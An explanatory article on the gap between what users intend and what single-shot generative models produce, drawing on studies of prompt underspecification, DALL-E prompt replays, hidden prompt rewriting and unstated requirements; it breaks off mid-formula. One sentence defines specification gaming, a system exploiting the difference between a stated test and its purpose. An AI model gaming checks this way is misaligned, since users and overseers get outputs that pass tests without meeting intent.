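# The intent-execution gap in single-shot generative models

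## What the intent-execution gap is and where intent can be lost

The intent-execution gap is the difference between what a user wants from a generative model and what the model produces. Generative models are programs trained on large collections of examples to produce text, pictures, video, sound or computer code. The simplest way to use one is single-shot generation, in which the user types a request (the prompt) and the model produces one output, without anyone asking a question, checking the output or revising it.

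Suppose a user whose friend Taylor is retiring types "Write a toast for Taylor" into a chatbot and gets a well-written wedding toast. The reply fits the prompt, which doesn't specify the occasion, but misses the user's intent. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) uses this request to show how much a short prompt leaves out. Its fuller version mentions a best friend's retirement party, a length of about five minutes, some humour and good wishes for the golf course. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines intent as the condition that a user's wish puts on the outcome. That condition holds even when the user leaves it out of the prompt, as with Taylor's retirement.

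### Where the idea comes from

*Vibe AIGC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) uses "Intent-Execution Gap" for the distance between what a creator broadly has in mind and "the stochastic, black-box nature of current single-shot models". In one of its examples, a commemorative video shows the wrong school uniform. The user cannot correct the uniform alone and can only "re-roll", which means running the generation again and hoping for a better result. The paper, from Nanjing University and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, proposes replacing the single generation with a planning program that divides the job among several models.

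Taken literally, their definition compares a wish with a type of machine, which seems hard to measure. Elsewhere in the same paper, they compare a complex creative vision with the flattened output that a model returns. This is easier to work with because both are results, one wanted and one delivered. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already defined an "intent gap" for images and video along these lines in *Bridging the Intent Gap*. They attributed it to prompts leaving out details that matter to the user and models misrepresenting details that the prompt does contain.

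Designers of ordinary machines met a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) described a bathtub with separate hot and cold taps. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but each depends on both taps, so making the water hotter at the same flow means opening the hot tap further and partly closing the cold one. Norman called the distance from a person's goals to the machine's controls the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the machine's state to the person's judgement of whether they have achieved the goal. With two spouts, for example, it can be hard to tell whether the mix is right. Norman credited the image of a gulf to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins.

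Norman also split the use of a machine into seven approximate stages. The person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and performs it. The person then perceives what happened, interprets it and compares it with the goal.

Prompting upsets this scheme because the user no longer chooses the actions. In a word processor, a user invokes an operation such as deleting a word. With a generative model, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the machine. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) start from this change in *Interactive AI Alignment*. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* applies it to Norman's stages, concluding that users mostly no longer have to specify actions but still have to form the intention, a stage that interface designers had usually taken for granted. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), on AI-generated 3D environments, adds that the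 same prompt can give different results, unlike a tap turned the same way twice. Norman's two gulfs therefore describe only part of what a prompting user has to cope with.

Subramonyam and colleagues call the new difficulty the gulf of envisioning. It is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them, and it has three parts:

- The *capability gap* is not knowing what the task should be. Someone who wants two pages cut to one has to settle what to keep and which nuances can go. A human writer settles this while writing, but the person with the prompt has not done any writing.
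- The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request, which is awkward when slight changes of wording can lead to very different outputs.
- The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect of the output. A user who never planned the toast has little to hold the draft against and may simply accept it.

The intentionality gap resembles Norman's gulf of evaluation but has a different cause. Norman's gulf arises when a machine's display is hard to read, and a better display narrows it. With the intentionality gap, a user may read a draft of a toast easily but be unable to judge it because they have not worked out what a good toast would contain.

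All three parts of the gulf of envisioning concern the user, so it doesn't cover cases where a model misinterprets a complete and well-worded prompt. Knowing how the model processes the words helps explain those failures.

### How a prompt becomes one output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text produced so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then samples a token (picks one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the text ends. Suppose the toast has reached "We are here tonight to celebrate Taylor's", and the model gives "wedding" a probability of 0.5, "birthday" 0.3 and "retirement" 0.1. The next sample settles the occasion, and every later token builds on it. A second run of the same prompt may well produce a birthday toast.

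A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still often produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen. Removing all this variation would make the model consistent, but if "wedding" is the most probable token, it would write a wedding toast every time,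 even if the user wanted another kind.

Image models get their randomness from somewhere else. The lecture notes of an MIT course on the subject turn the task of generating an image of a dog into the problem of sampling from a probability distribution, which amounts to drawing one picture out of all the pictures that might answer the description. Most current image generators are diffusion models, and modern ones use a technique called flow matching, according to *Premier* (2026). The basic steps appear in *Rethinking UMM Visual Generation* (2026). In training, the developers blend a real picture $x$ with random noise $z$:

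$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,z$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. A neural network $F$ learns the direction $z - x$ that leads from picture to noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and follows the learned direction backwards to $t=0$, solving

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = F(x_t, t, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt. A separate text model such as T5 or CLIP converts the prompt into numbers, and the network relates these to the unfinished picture through a mechanism called attention, as *Not all tokens contribute equally to diffusion learning* (2026) describes. The prompt therefore steers the picture all along the path.

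The path is deterministic, so the equation produces the same picture whenever the noise and the prompt are the same. The randomness comes from the starting noise, and re-rolling a model of this type means starting again from different noise. If the prompt doesn't describe the school uniform, the noise and the training data determine what the pupils wear.

### Three points of loss

Intent can be lost when the user puts it into words, when the model turns those words into an output, and when someone checks the output or nobody does. The closest precedent is Terry and colleagues' division of user-machine alignment into specification, process and evaluation. Their "process" differs somewhat from the second stage here, because it concerns how much control the user has over how the machine works, such as which software libraries it uses. A user may not care about that if the result is right.

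**Putting intent into words.** A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out details that may matter and several conflicting results fit it. For example, "Write a TODO app", the running example in *Interactive AI Alignment*, doesn't specify a programming language, platform or list of features, and "A photo of a street", from Cheng and colleagues, doesn't specify the time of day, architecture or crowd. Every prompt leaves something out, but many omissions do no harm. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted unspecified details into three kinds, according to what the user has already decided.

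An *underconstrained* detail is one where any reasonable choice will do. For example, a user of Sonora, a system for building 3D soundscapes, may ask by voice for a new sound without specifying its volume or position. Sonora then uses default values unless the user changes them.

A detail is *underexpressed* when the user knows what they want but has not conveyed it. A parent setting up the sensing system Gensors may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to state the criteria. Gensors lets the parent supply examples or annotated images instead.

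A detail is *indeterminate* when the user has not yet decided what they want but is not indifferent to the result. For example, a designer starts work in the sketching tool ImaginationVellum without a fixed concept and arranges sketches and images on a canvas to work one out. The designer would accept some alternatives and reject others, and would form a preference by judging them.

Taylor's toast could easily contain all three. The order of two anecdotes may not matter, the occasion certainly does, and the speaker may not know how rude the jokes should be until they have read some. A default order for the anecdotes is fine, but a default occasion could ruin the toast. These cases look identical in the prompt. Ram and colleagues classified what each system's design assumes about its users, so their review shows which assumptions designers make, but not how often they are correct.

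Intent can be lost when a model turns the words of a prompt into an output. Cheng and colleagues gave an image model the prompt "A black laptop and a yellow chair". The picture had no laptop, and the chair had taken on the laptop's black colour. A clearer description would hardly have helped, since the prompt already contained both objects and both colours.

It is often hard to tell from one bad output whether the model chose the wrong interpretation of the prompt or chose the right one and failed to carry it out. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) separates the two experimentally, using robots controlled by models that turn images and language into movements. The researchers broke each compound task into a sequence of events that left nothing to interpret, and varied only how they presented it. Giving the robot one event at a time worked substantially better than giving it the whole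 sequence in one prompt. Returning the arm to its home position before each event helped further for all three models, because they then started from positions closer to those in their training. Neither change added information about the task, so the failures they removed were failures of execution.

**Checking the output.** Checking is the last chance to catch intent lost at either of the earlier points. Some outputs are harder to check than others. A person can usually tell whether a picture is acceptable by looking at it, but a TODO app may run to hundreds of lines of code, as Terry and colleagues point out, and the user has to find out whether the code works.

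A check also needs something to compare the output with. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI agents that write software, distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and the requirements they state, from an evaluation gap, where the check accepts a program that violates the stated requirements. It adds a "model gap" for wrong assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. Closing the evaluation gap does not close the requirement gap. A flawless checker that has only the prompt would catch the missing laptop, but it would accept the wedding toast as a response to "Write a toast for Taylor." To reject that toast, it would need information about Taylor. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits the difference between the stated test and the purpose behind it.

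### A simple model of success

The first two points of loss fit into one line of arithmetic. If an output succeeds only when the model has the right reading and also carries it out, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right reading}) \times P(\text{carried out, given the right reading})$$

As a hypothetical example, if a model interprets a request correctly 70% of the time and carries out a correct interpretation successfully 60% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 42% of the time.

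Now let the model try five times, and let a perfect checker, one that knows the user's intent, pick out a success if there is one. Assume that the attempts are independent in execution but share one fixed reading. If the reading is right, all five fail with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The overall chance of success is

$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.4^5) \approx 0.69$$

Two attempts would have given 59% and three 66%, so the gains shrink quickly. No number of attempts can get past 70%, because in the other 30% of cases every attempt produces the wrong thing, such as a wedding toast instead of a retirement toast, however well it is written.

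The ceiling depends on the reading staying fixed. If each attempt chose a new reading, with the same 0.7 chance of being right, five attempts would succeed about 93% of the time ($1 - 0.58^5$). Real models presumably lie in between. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "wedding" will behave much like the fixed case. The perfect checker matters just as much. If the checker cannot tell good outputs from bad ones and picks at random, five attempts have the same 42% success rate as one. Where the open detail is indeterminate, the formula does not really apply, since there is no right reading until the user has seen some alternatives.

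Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the gap may be "a temporary symptom of insufficient model scale", which better models will close without extra machinery. This is quite plausible for the execution factor. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 would increase single-shot success from 42% to 70%. The reading factor is harder to fix this way. A better model can make better use of its context, and research on intent alignment, the property of a system that is trying to do what its user wants, is relevant here. But suppose that seven in ten people who type "Write a toast for Taylor" are going to a wedding. A model that has only those five words and has to answer at once can do no better than write for the wedding, and it will be wrong three times in ten however capable it is.

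## Recreating a known picture from words alone

Researchers can measure how much intent gets lost between a user and a model only if they know what the user wanted, and usually only the user knows that. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) supplied the intent themselves. They showed each participant a finished picture and asked them to copy it as closely as they could by writing prompts for an image model. The picture settled every detail, so anything a prompt left out was something the participant had not expressed, rather than something they had not decided.

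### The experiment

The researchers recruited people in December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 participants. Each participant got one of 15 pictures at random, from a mix of business and marketing images, graphic design and architectural photography. One picture showed a blonde woman in a surgical mask and black gloves, holding a red basket of groceries.

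Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least 10 prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The model had no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture. The researchers explained this beforehand, but many second prompts still referred back to the first, which probably explains why the average score fell on the second attempt before recovering.

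The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three systems, without saying which. One group used OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, and the other two used its successor, DALL-E 3. By default, OpenAI's software had the language model GPT-4 rewrite every DALL-E 3 prompt, typically adding detail, before sending it to the image model. One DALL-E 3 group used this default. For the other, the researchers added a hidden line telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. Jahani and colleagues report in an appendix that GPT-4 still changed 59% of that group's prompts, though much more lightly than in the default group.

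To keep lucky draws from counting, the researchers generated 10 images from each prompt and averaged their scores. The score came from CLIP, which can turn pictures as well as prompts into lists of numbers. If $a$ is the list for the target and $b$ the list for the copy, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

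### Splitting the gain between model and prompts

People using DALL-E 3 with its prompt rewriting mostly suppressed scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random DALL-E 3 attempt would score higher than a random DALL-E 2 attempt at the same picture about 55% of the time.

The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was about the same, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. The gain could therefore have come from the better model or from the better prompts.

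To find out, the researchers "replayed" the prompts in 2024, running those from both groups on both models. They regenerated the original pairings too, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime. Write $Q(p,m)$ for the average similarity when prompts written with DALL-E $p$ run on DALL-E $m$. The gain then splits into two parts:

$$Q(3,3)-Q(2,2)=\underbrace{Q(2,3)-Q(2,2)}_{\text{model effect}}+\underbrace{Q(3,3)-Q(2,3)}_{\text{prompting effect}}$$

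The model effect, the gain from using old prompts with the upgraded model, was 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The prompting effect, the further gain from prompts that people wrote while using the new model, was 0.0079, or 48% (49% in the abstract of the 2025 preprint). The two effects don't sum exactly to the total because the researchers estimated each one separately.

| Prompts written with | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
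|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The "half" figure depends on the order of the calculation, which upgrades the model first and the prompts second. If the prompts are upgraded first, they add only 0.0020 on the old model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and nearly 90% of the gain is attributed to the model. Neither order is more correct. More than a third of the gain appeared only when the new prompts and new model were combined, presumably because DALL-E 2 could not use the extra description.

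The estimate of the prompting effect is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, which ranges from almost none of the gain to almost all of it. The split also covers only the improvement from one model to the other, so it does not show that half of the remaining errors in the copies came from bad prompts.

The paper also offers a theory of the effect. The replay results don't depend on this theory, which predicts the opposite of what happened. It sets quality at $1-e^{-\theta s x}$, where $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill and $x$ the user's effort, and each unit of effort lowers the user's payoff by $k$. The best level of effort is then $\ln(\theta s/k)/(\theta s)$. When $k$ is small, as the paper assumes, this level falls as the model improves. With $s=1$ and $k=0.01$, for example, doubling $\theta$ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the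 best effort from 7.8 to 4.6 and makes the prompting effect negative. Participants should therefore have put less effort into prompting the better model, but they wrote more. Perhaps they learned from using DALL-E 3 that detail improved their results, which the formula leaves out because it assumes users already know $\theta$.

CLIP similarity is a proxy for the participants' goal, a faithful copy, so Jahani and colleagues repeated the analysis with DreamSim, a newer measure that tracks human judgements of similarity more closely. The split was 54% to 45%. When they rescaled the CLIP scores to account for some pictures being harder than others, it was 43% to 56%. Both effects were therefore present under each measure, though their exact shares varied.

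### Why the hidden rewriting hurt

Participants whose DALL-E 3 prompts went through GPT-4's full rewriting beat the DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069. The rewriting erased 58% of the gain (95% interval 40% to 76%). The remaining gain is slightly smaller than the 0.0084 that old DALL-E 2 prompts gained from a plain replay, so the rewriting seems to have cancelled roughly all the improvement participants achieved by adapting their prompts. The true loss may be larger, since GPT-4 also altered many prompts in the comparison group.

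The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4, which received the prompt but not the target image, had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. One target was a mostly white abstract painting with red and blue lines crossing in the middle, and one participant asked for lines shaped a bit like a # sign with some splatter, "but not too much". If a rewriter added thick brushstrokes or a gallery wall to that prompt, the detail would be a reasonable guess about an abstract painting but would make the copy worse.

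The image model also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. The experiment did not test why having GPT-4 add details first would do harm, but there are two plausible reasons. First, when people describe a picture in front of them, what they leave out is informative. They don't mention a gallery wall, for example, because there isn't one. The image model may well leave the background plain if the prompt doesn't mention a wall, but it will usually paint one if GPT-4 adds it to the prompt. Second, hidden rewriting makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A participant who changes one word and gets a very different picture can't tell whether their word or GPT-4's additions caused the difference.

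Rewriting a prompt without seeing the target can still help if someone who knows the target picks the best result. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) ran another copying task, giving a language model only each person's first prompt and asking it for variations. They generated a picture from each variation and counted only the one closest to the target. With as many tries as the people had, the variations achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts, and with 20 tries they achieved 87%. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4's version of the prompt replaced the participant's, and the average score included the bad guesses along with the good ones.

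Automatic rewriting is still common. According to OpenAI's current documentation, its main model (GPT-5.5, for example) automatically revises image prompts, though developers can read the revised text. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an open image model, says that competing models often add invented details that drift from the user's intent, and proposes a rewriter that acts as a translator instead. *Lens* (2026) instructs its rewriter not to add important objects but permits "reasonable visual details", which could still be wrong for a particular target. *Maestro* (2025) describes a language model that sometimes "fixed" fantastical requests because they were illogical. Still, *GenOlympiad* (2026) found that rewriting can more than double an image model's score on hard prompts.

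### Does the split hold for newer models?

Nobody can now repeat the experiment with the same models, because OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The company's current image model is GPT-Image-2.6. Nobody appears to have published a replay of old prompts on the image models of 2025 or 2026, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 51%. Other copying studies give some idea of whether wording still matters.

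Jahani and colleagues took the targets for their DALL-E experiment from stock-image sites, and perhaps neither DALL-E model could have produced some of them under any prompt. Vafa and colleagues split a user's shortfall into a producibility gap, between the best conceivable output and the best one the model can make, and a steerability gap, between the model's best output and what the user gets. They eliminated the first gap, and with it the doubt about whether the model could produce the target, by sampling each target from the model that participants had to use.

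The study covered 10 image models, including two DALL-E models and several versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. Participants had five attempts to reproduce each target picture. Human raters found 60% of the copies unsatisfactory, and they judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, when chance would be 50%. In 54% of cases, they thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. Those prompts were decent descriptions, so a good part of the mismatch arose when the model turned them into pictures. People did better when they could choose between suggested image variations instead of rewriting their prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, the last image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time when they chose between variations, compared with 55% when they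 rewrote prompts.

*AtelierEval* (2026) covers more recent models. In its imitation tasks, 24 novices and 24 skilled users each wrote a single prompt for a target picture, with no chance to see the result and revise. Language models did the same task. The researchers ran every prompt on several image models, kept the best of four images, and had an automated judge check prompt and picture against a list of the target's features.

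| Who wrote the prompt | Features in the prompt | Features in the picture (Flux.1 Pro) | Features in the picture (GPT-Image-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40.4% | 40.9% | 43.8% |
| Skilled users | 71.3% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told to reason step by step | 66.6% | 57.3% | 77.5% |

GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's 2025 model, reproduced about as many features of the target picture as people had described, though not necessarily the same ones. The novices therefore seem to have lost most of the picture when putting it into words. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the novices, and unlike the hidden GPT-4 rewriter, it could see the target.

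Switching from Flux to GPT-Image-1 added 17 points for skilled users and only 3 for novices. As in the DALL-E result, changing the model helped most when the prompt contained more information. The two models score similarly on standard benchmarks, and GPT-Image-1 has a built-in prompt rewriter, so the gain can't be credited simply to a better model. The rewriter did no visible harm here, but a checklist of wanted features would mostly miss unwanted additions, which were the problem in 2023. Rewriting did hurt in a separate set of tasks with written requirements. GPT-Image-1 met 69.6% of the requirements when given the task description directly, but under 50% when a leading language model first turned the description into a prompt.

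So wording still matters a great deal when the target is fixed, at least with 2025 models. As models get better at following prompts, further upgrades do less for a user who describes only 40% of the picture.

### When there is no picture to copy

Most people who open an image generator have something vaguer in mind than a finished picture. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of texture-design tools, people using Google's Nano Banana image model struggled to describe what they wanted and to imagine the result before they saw it.

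In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment with the DALL-E models, in which 1,857 participants designed logos from a short client brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. This time the model effect accounted for about 93% of the gain and the prompting effect for 7%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hidden rewriting made no clear difference either.

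Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters less when the goal is open-ended. That may be right, but the experiment also changed what counted as success. A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged which of two logos better satisfied the client's brief. The researchers tried to check its choices against human ratings, but the raters disagreed too much to serve as a standard. Nobody recorded what the participants had in mind. Someone who pictured a plain green badge and got an ornate barn covered in hops could have won every comparison with a logo they didn't want.

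## Requirements that a prompt leaves unsaid

A developer who writes a prompt for a chatbot has to cover requests that users haven't made yet. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, examines such prompts. Its running example is a prompt for a trip adviser, found online, which tells the model to be friendly and casual, ask about interests and diet, and stay away from bookings. The prompt doesn't mention visas or the weather. When a traveller types "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July", the model may or may not bring up entry requirements, and either answer complies with the prompt.

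Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified only if the requirements it omits are essential. The visa reminder doesn't quite fit any of the three kinds of unspecified detail that Ram and colleagues described. The developer never thought of it but would agree at once if somebody brought it up, so they aren't indifferent to it and wouldn't need to compare drafts to form a preference.

### How the experiment worked

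The researchers chose three jobs for a model: advising on trips, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They drew up 20 requirements for each. About a third came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o suggested the rest, partly by listing what could go wrong and partly by checking smaller models' answers for mistakes. Human annotators then picked the suggestions they considered important. Of the final 60 requirements, 40% were conditional, like the visa reminder, which matters only for foreign travel.

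Each test prompt included 10 of the 20 requirements. One prompt contained requirements 1 to 10, another 2 to 11, and so on, wrapping from 20 back to 1. Every requirement therefore appeared in 10 prompts and was missing from 10, and comparing the two groups shows how much difference stating it makes. The researchers judged the answers with a short program where possible and otherwise with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these judgements agreed with 95.6%.

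The main test covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

### What the models filled in

When a prompt left out a requirement, the rate at which models met it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

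| Kind of requirement | Share met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some cases | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' own prompts | 65.2% |
| Suggested after reading models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, vary little between jobs, so AI companies have probably trained their models to follow them. A weather warning, by contrast, depends on the place, the month and the planned activity. Even the low figure for conditional requirements overstates performance, because the judging model was instructed to pass any requirement that didn't apply. For example, an adviser planning a domestic trip passed the visa test without doing anything.

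Judging by the figure for their own prompts, developers spend much of their effort asking for things the model would have done anyway. Only 14% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, although the models most needed help with conditional requirements.

The overall 41.1% depends on who wrote the list of requirements, so it shouldn't be taken as a general property of language models. More than 40% of the requirements were on the list because smaller models had already missed them. When the researchers added two more jobs, health advice and lesson planning, the share of unstated requirements that models almost always met was only 25.1%. The drop from leaving a requirement unstated was more stable. In the added jobs, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, a gap of 24 points.

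Newer models still show this gap. In *DevIntent* (2026), a study of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated the stated requirement in 5.7% of its programs and the first hidden one in 42.9%. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated jobs with unstated constraints that a model could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the jobs.

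### Defaults and the people they suit

A model has to do something about visas even when its prompt doesn't mention them. Its default is what it does without instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation.

Some defaults are deliberate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a request for code, where the reply could explain the code at length or just deliver something that runs. OpenAI argues that a written default makes behaviour more predictable than leaving the model to work this out from general principles each time. Hints in the context can override many defaults, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice doesn't have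 to add that swearing is allowed. OpenAI also accepts that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

Models learn other defaults that nobody wrote down. Companies train models on sample answers and on people's ratings of competing answers, so a model learns what people usually like. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, the China itinerary runs from Beijing to Xi'an to Shanghai. That is a sensible guess for a first visit, but someone who has already seen all three cities would get the same plan from the same prompt, and for them it is poor advice.

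Choosing what most people want is not always the best policy, even for a model that knows nothing about the user. Suppose that one traveller in twenty needs a visa and doesn't realise it, and that missing the flight is 100 times as bad as reading an unnecessary reminder. If $p$ is the share of travellers who need the reminder, $L$ the loss from omitting it and $c$ the nuisance of reading it, the model should include it whenever

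$$pL > (1-p)c$$

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.95 (with $c=1$), so the answer should include the reminder even though 95% of readers have no use for it. Training on ratings may not be a good way to teach a model to include such reminders, because a rater comparing two itineraries won't miss a flight if the reminder is left out, and may well prefer the shorter itinerary.

People's expectations of chatbots also make guessing harder. In a user study, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expect different things from a language model than from a person when they ask both the same question. A guess that would be right in a conversation between two people can therefore be wrong when a chatbot makes it.

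### When the model changes

A model's defaults come from training, so a new version can have different ones. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three generations of Llama 3. Most results stayed the same or improved with an update, but 22.9% got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When GPT-4o moved from its May to its August version, it became 48% less likely, on average, to produce skimmable text. A developer who relied on the May version to write skimmable text without being asked would have had no warning of the change.

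Defaults can also shift when a developer edits an unrelated part of the prompt. Success on an unstated requirement varied with which other requirements the prompt contained, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Some of this variation came from conflicting requirements. After the researchers removed those, success on stated requirements varied by only 0.8 points, while success on unstated ones still varied by 7 to 8 points.

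Stating a requirement partly protects a prompt against model updates. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results. Earlier models had interpreted some instructions loosely or skipped them, while the new one follows them literally, so an instruction that previously had no effect can start to change the output.

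### Why stating everything is no cure

Writing all 20 requirements into the prompt is likely to make models less reliable at following each one. Yang and colleagues tested prompts containing 1, 5, 10 and 19 of the requirements. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was stated alone. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. The paper's figure of a 19% drop is the difference, in percentage points, between 98.7% and 79.7%.

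Some requirements conflict with each other. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered success on the other by more than 5 points. For example, keeping an explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with describing its error handling. The researchers attribute other losses to the models' limited ability to follow instructions, including an 81-point fall in GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples. Part of that fall may instead reflect the difficulty of the task, since the same list limited explanations to 500 words and required them to include more than a dozen other things.

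How much of this is still true depends on what the instructions ask for. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) told 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize puts the practical ceiling for current models at around 2,000 instructions, up from 200 to 300 a year earlier.

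However, including a word is among the easiest instructions to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, mixed 36 types of constraint, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a limit on word length or a banned letter. GPT-5.5's chance of satisfying all of them at once fell below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, it fell below 50% at three or fewer. As the list grew, compliance with required words was among the least affected and compliance with running counts among the most, so Vasileva's results are compatible with Arize's.

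Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent. If a model meets each of 19 requirements 85% of the time, and its misses are independent, it meets all 19 in only 4.6% of answers ($0.85^{19}$). At 99% each, it would meet all 19 in 83% of answers.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) shows the same steep fall with longer lists. The task was a short essay, and most of the rules required or banned a particular word. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. Current models can also fail on short lists if the constraints are awkward enough. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on format constraints, satisfied every constraint in only 48.4% of tasks, none of which had more than three such constraints.

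None of these tests resembles a trip adviser much. AdvancedIF comes closer, with expert-written conversations and up to 20 criteria for each, including tone and content. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of the conversations. The arrangement of a long prompt also matters. *LIFT* (2026) found that constraints on other parts of a document barely affected leading models, while smaller models steadily got worse. This is encouraging for a long report with separate rules for each chapter, but less so for a trip adviser, because most of its requirements apply to the same short answer.

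A current model could therefore probably follow Yang and colleagues' lists better than GPT-4o did. But their newest test, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, still showed the pattern.

### Choosing what to state

Adding a requirement to a long prompt makes the model less likely to meet the others. Llama's score fell 19 points as the number of requirements rose from 1 to 19, or roughly one point per addition. If the decline is even, adding a nineteenth requirement lowers the scores of the other 18 by about one point each, or about 19 points in total. Stating a requirement raises its own score by 22.6 points on average, so an average requirement is just about worth including. A requirement that the model already meets by default gains nothing from being stated and still lowers the scores of the others.

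Yang and colleagues built two optimisers, programs that search for a better prompt, to exploit this. Both use the automatic judges to measure how many of the 20 requirements the answers meet, including any the prompt doesn't state. They tested both optimisers on Llama, starting from prompts with 19 requirements.

The optimiser COPRO-R changes the prompt's wording. It adapts a tool called COPRO, which has a language model propose rewritten prompts, tests them and keeps the best. COPRO normally uses a general score from 1 to 10, but COPRO-R uses the success rate on the requirements instead. Its prompts tended to group related requirements in a more logical order, and accuracy rose by 5.8 points.

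The Bayesian optimiser leaves the wording alone and chooses which requirements to state. It represents each as a switch $r_i$, set to 1 if the requirement goes into the prompt and 0 if it stays out, and looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r)$$

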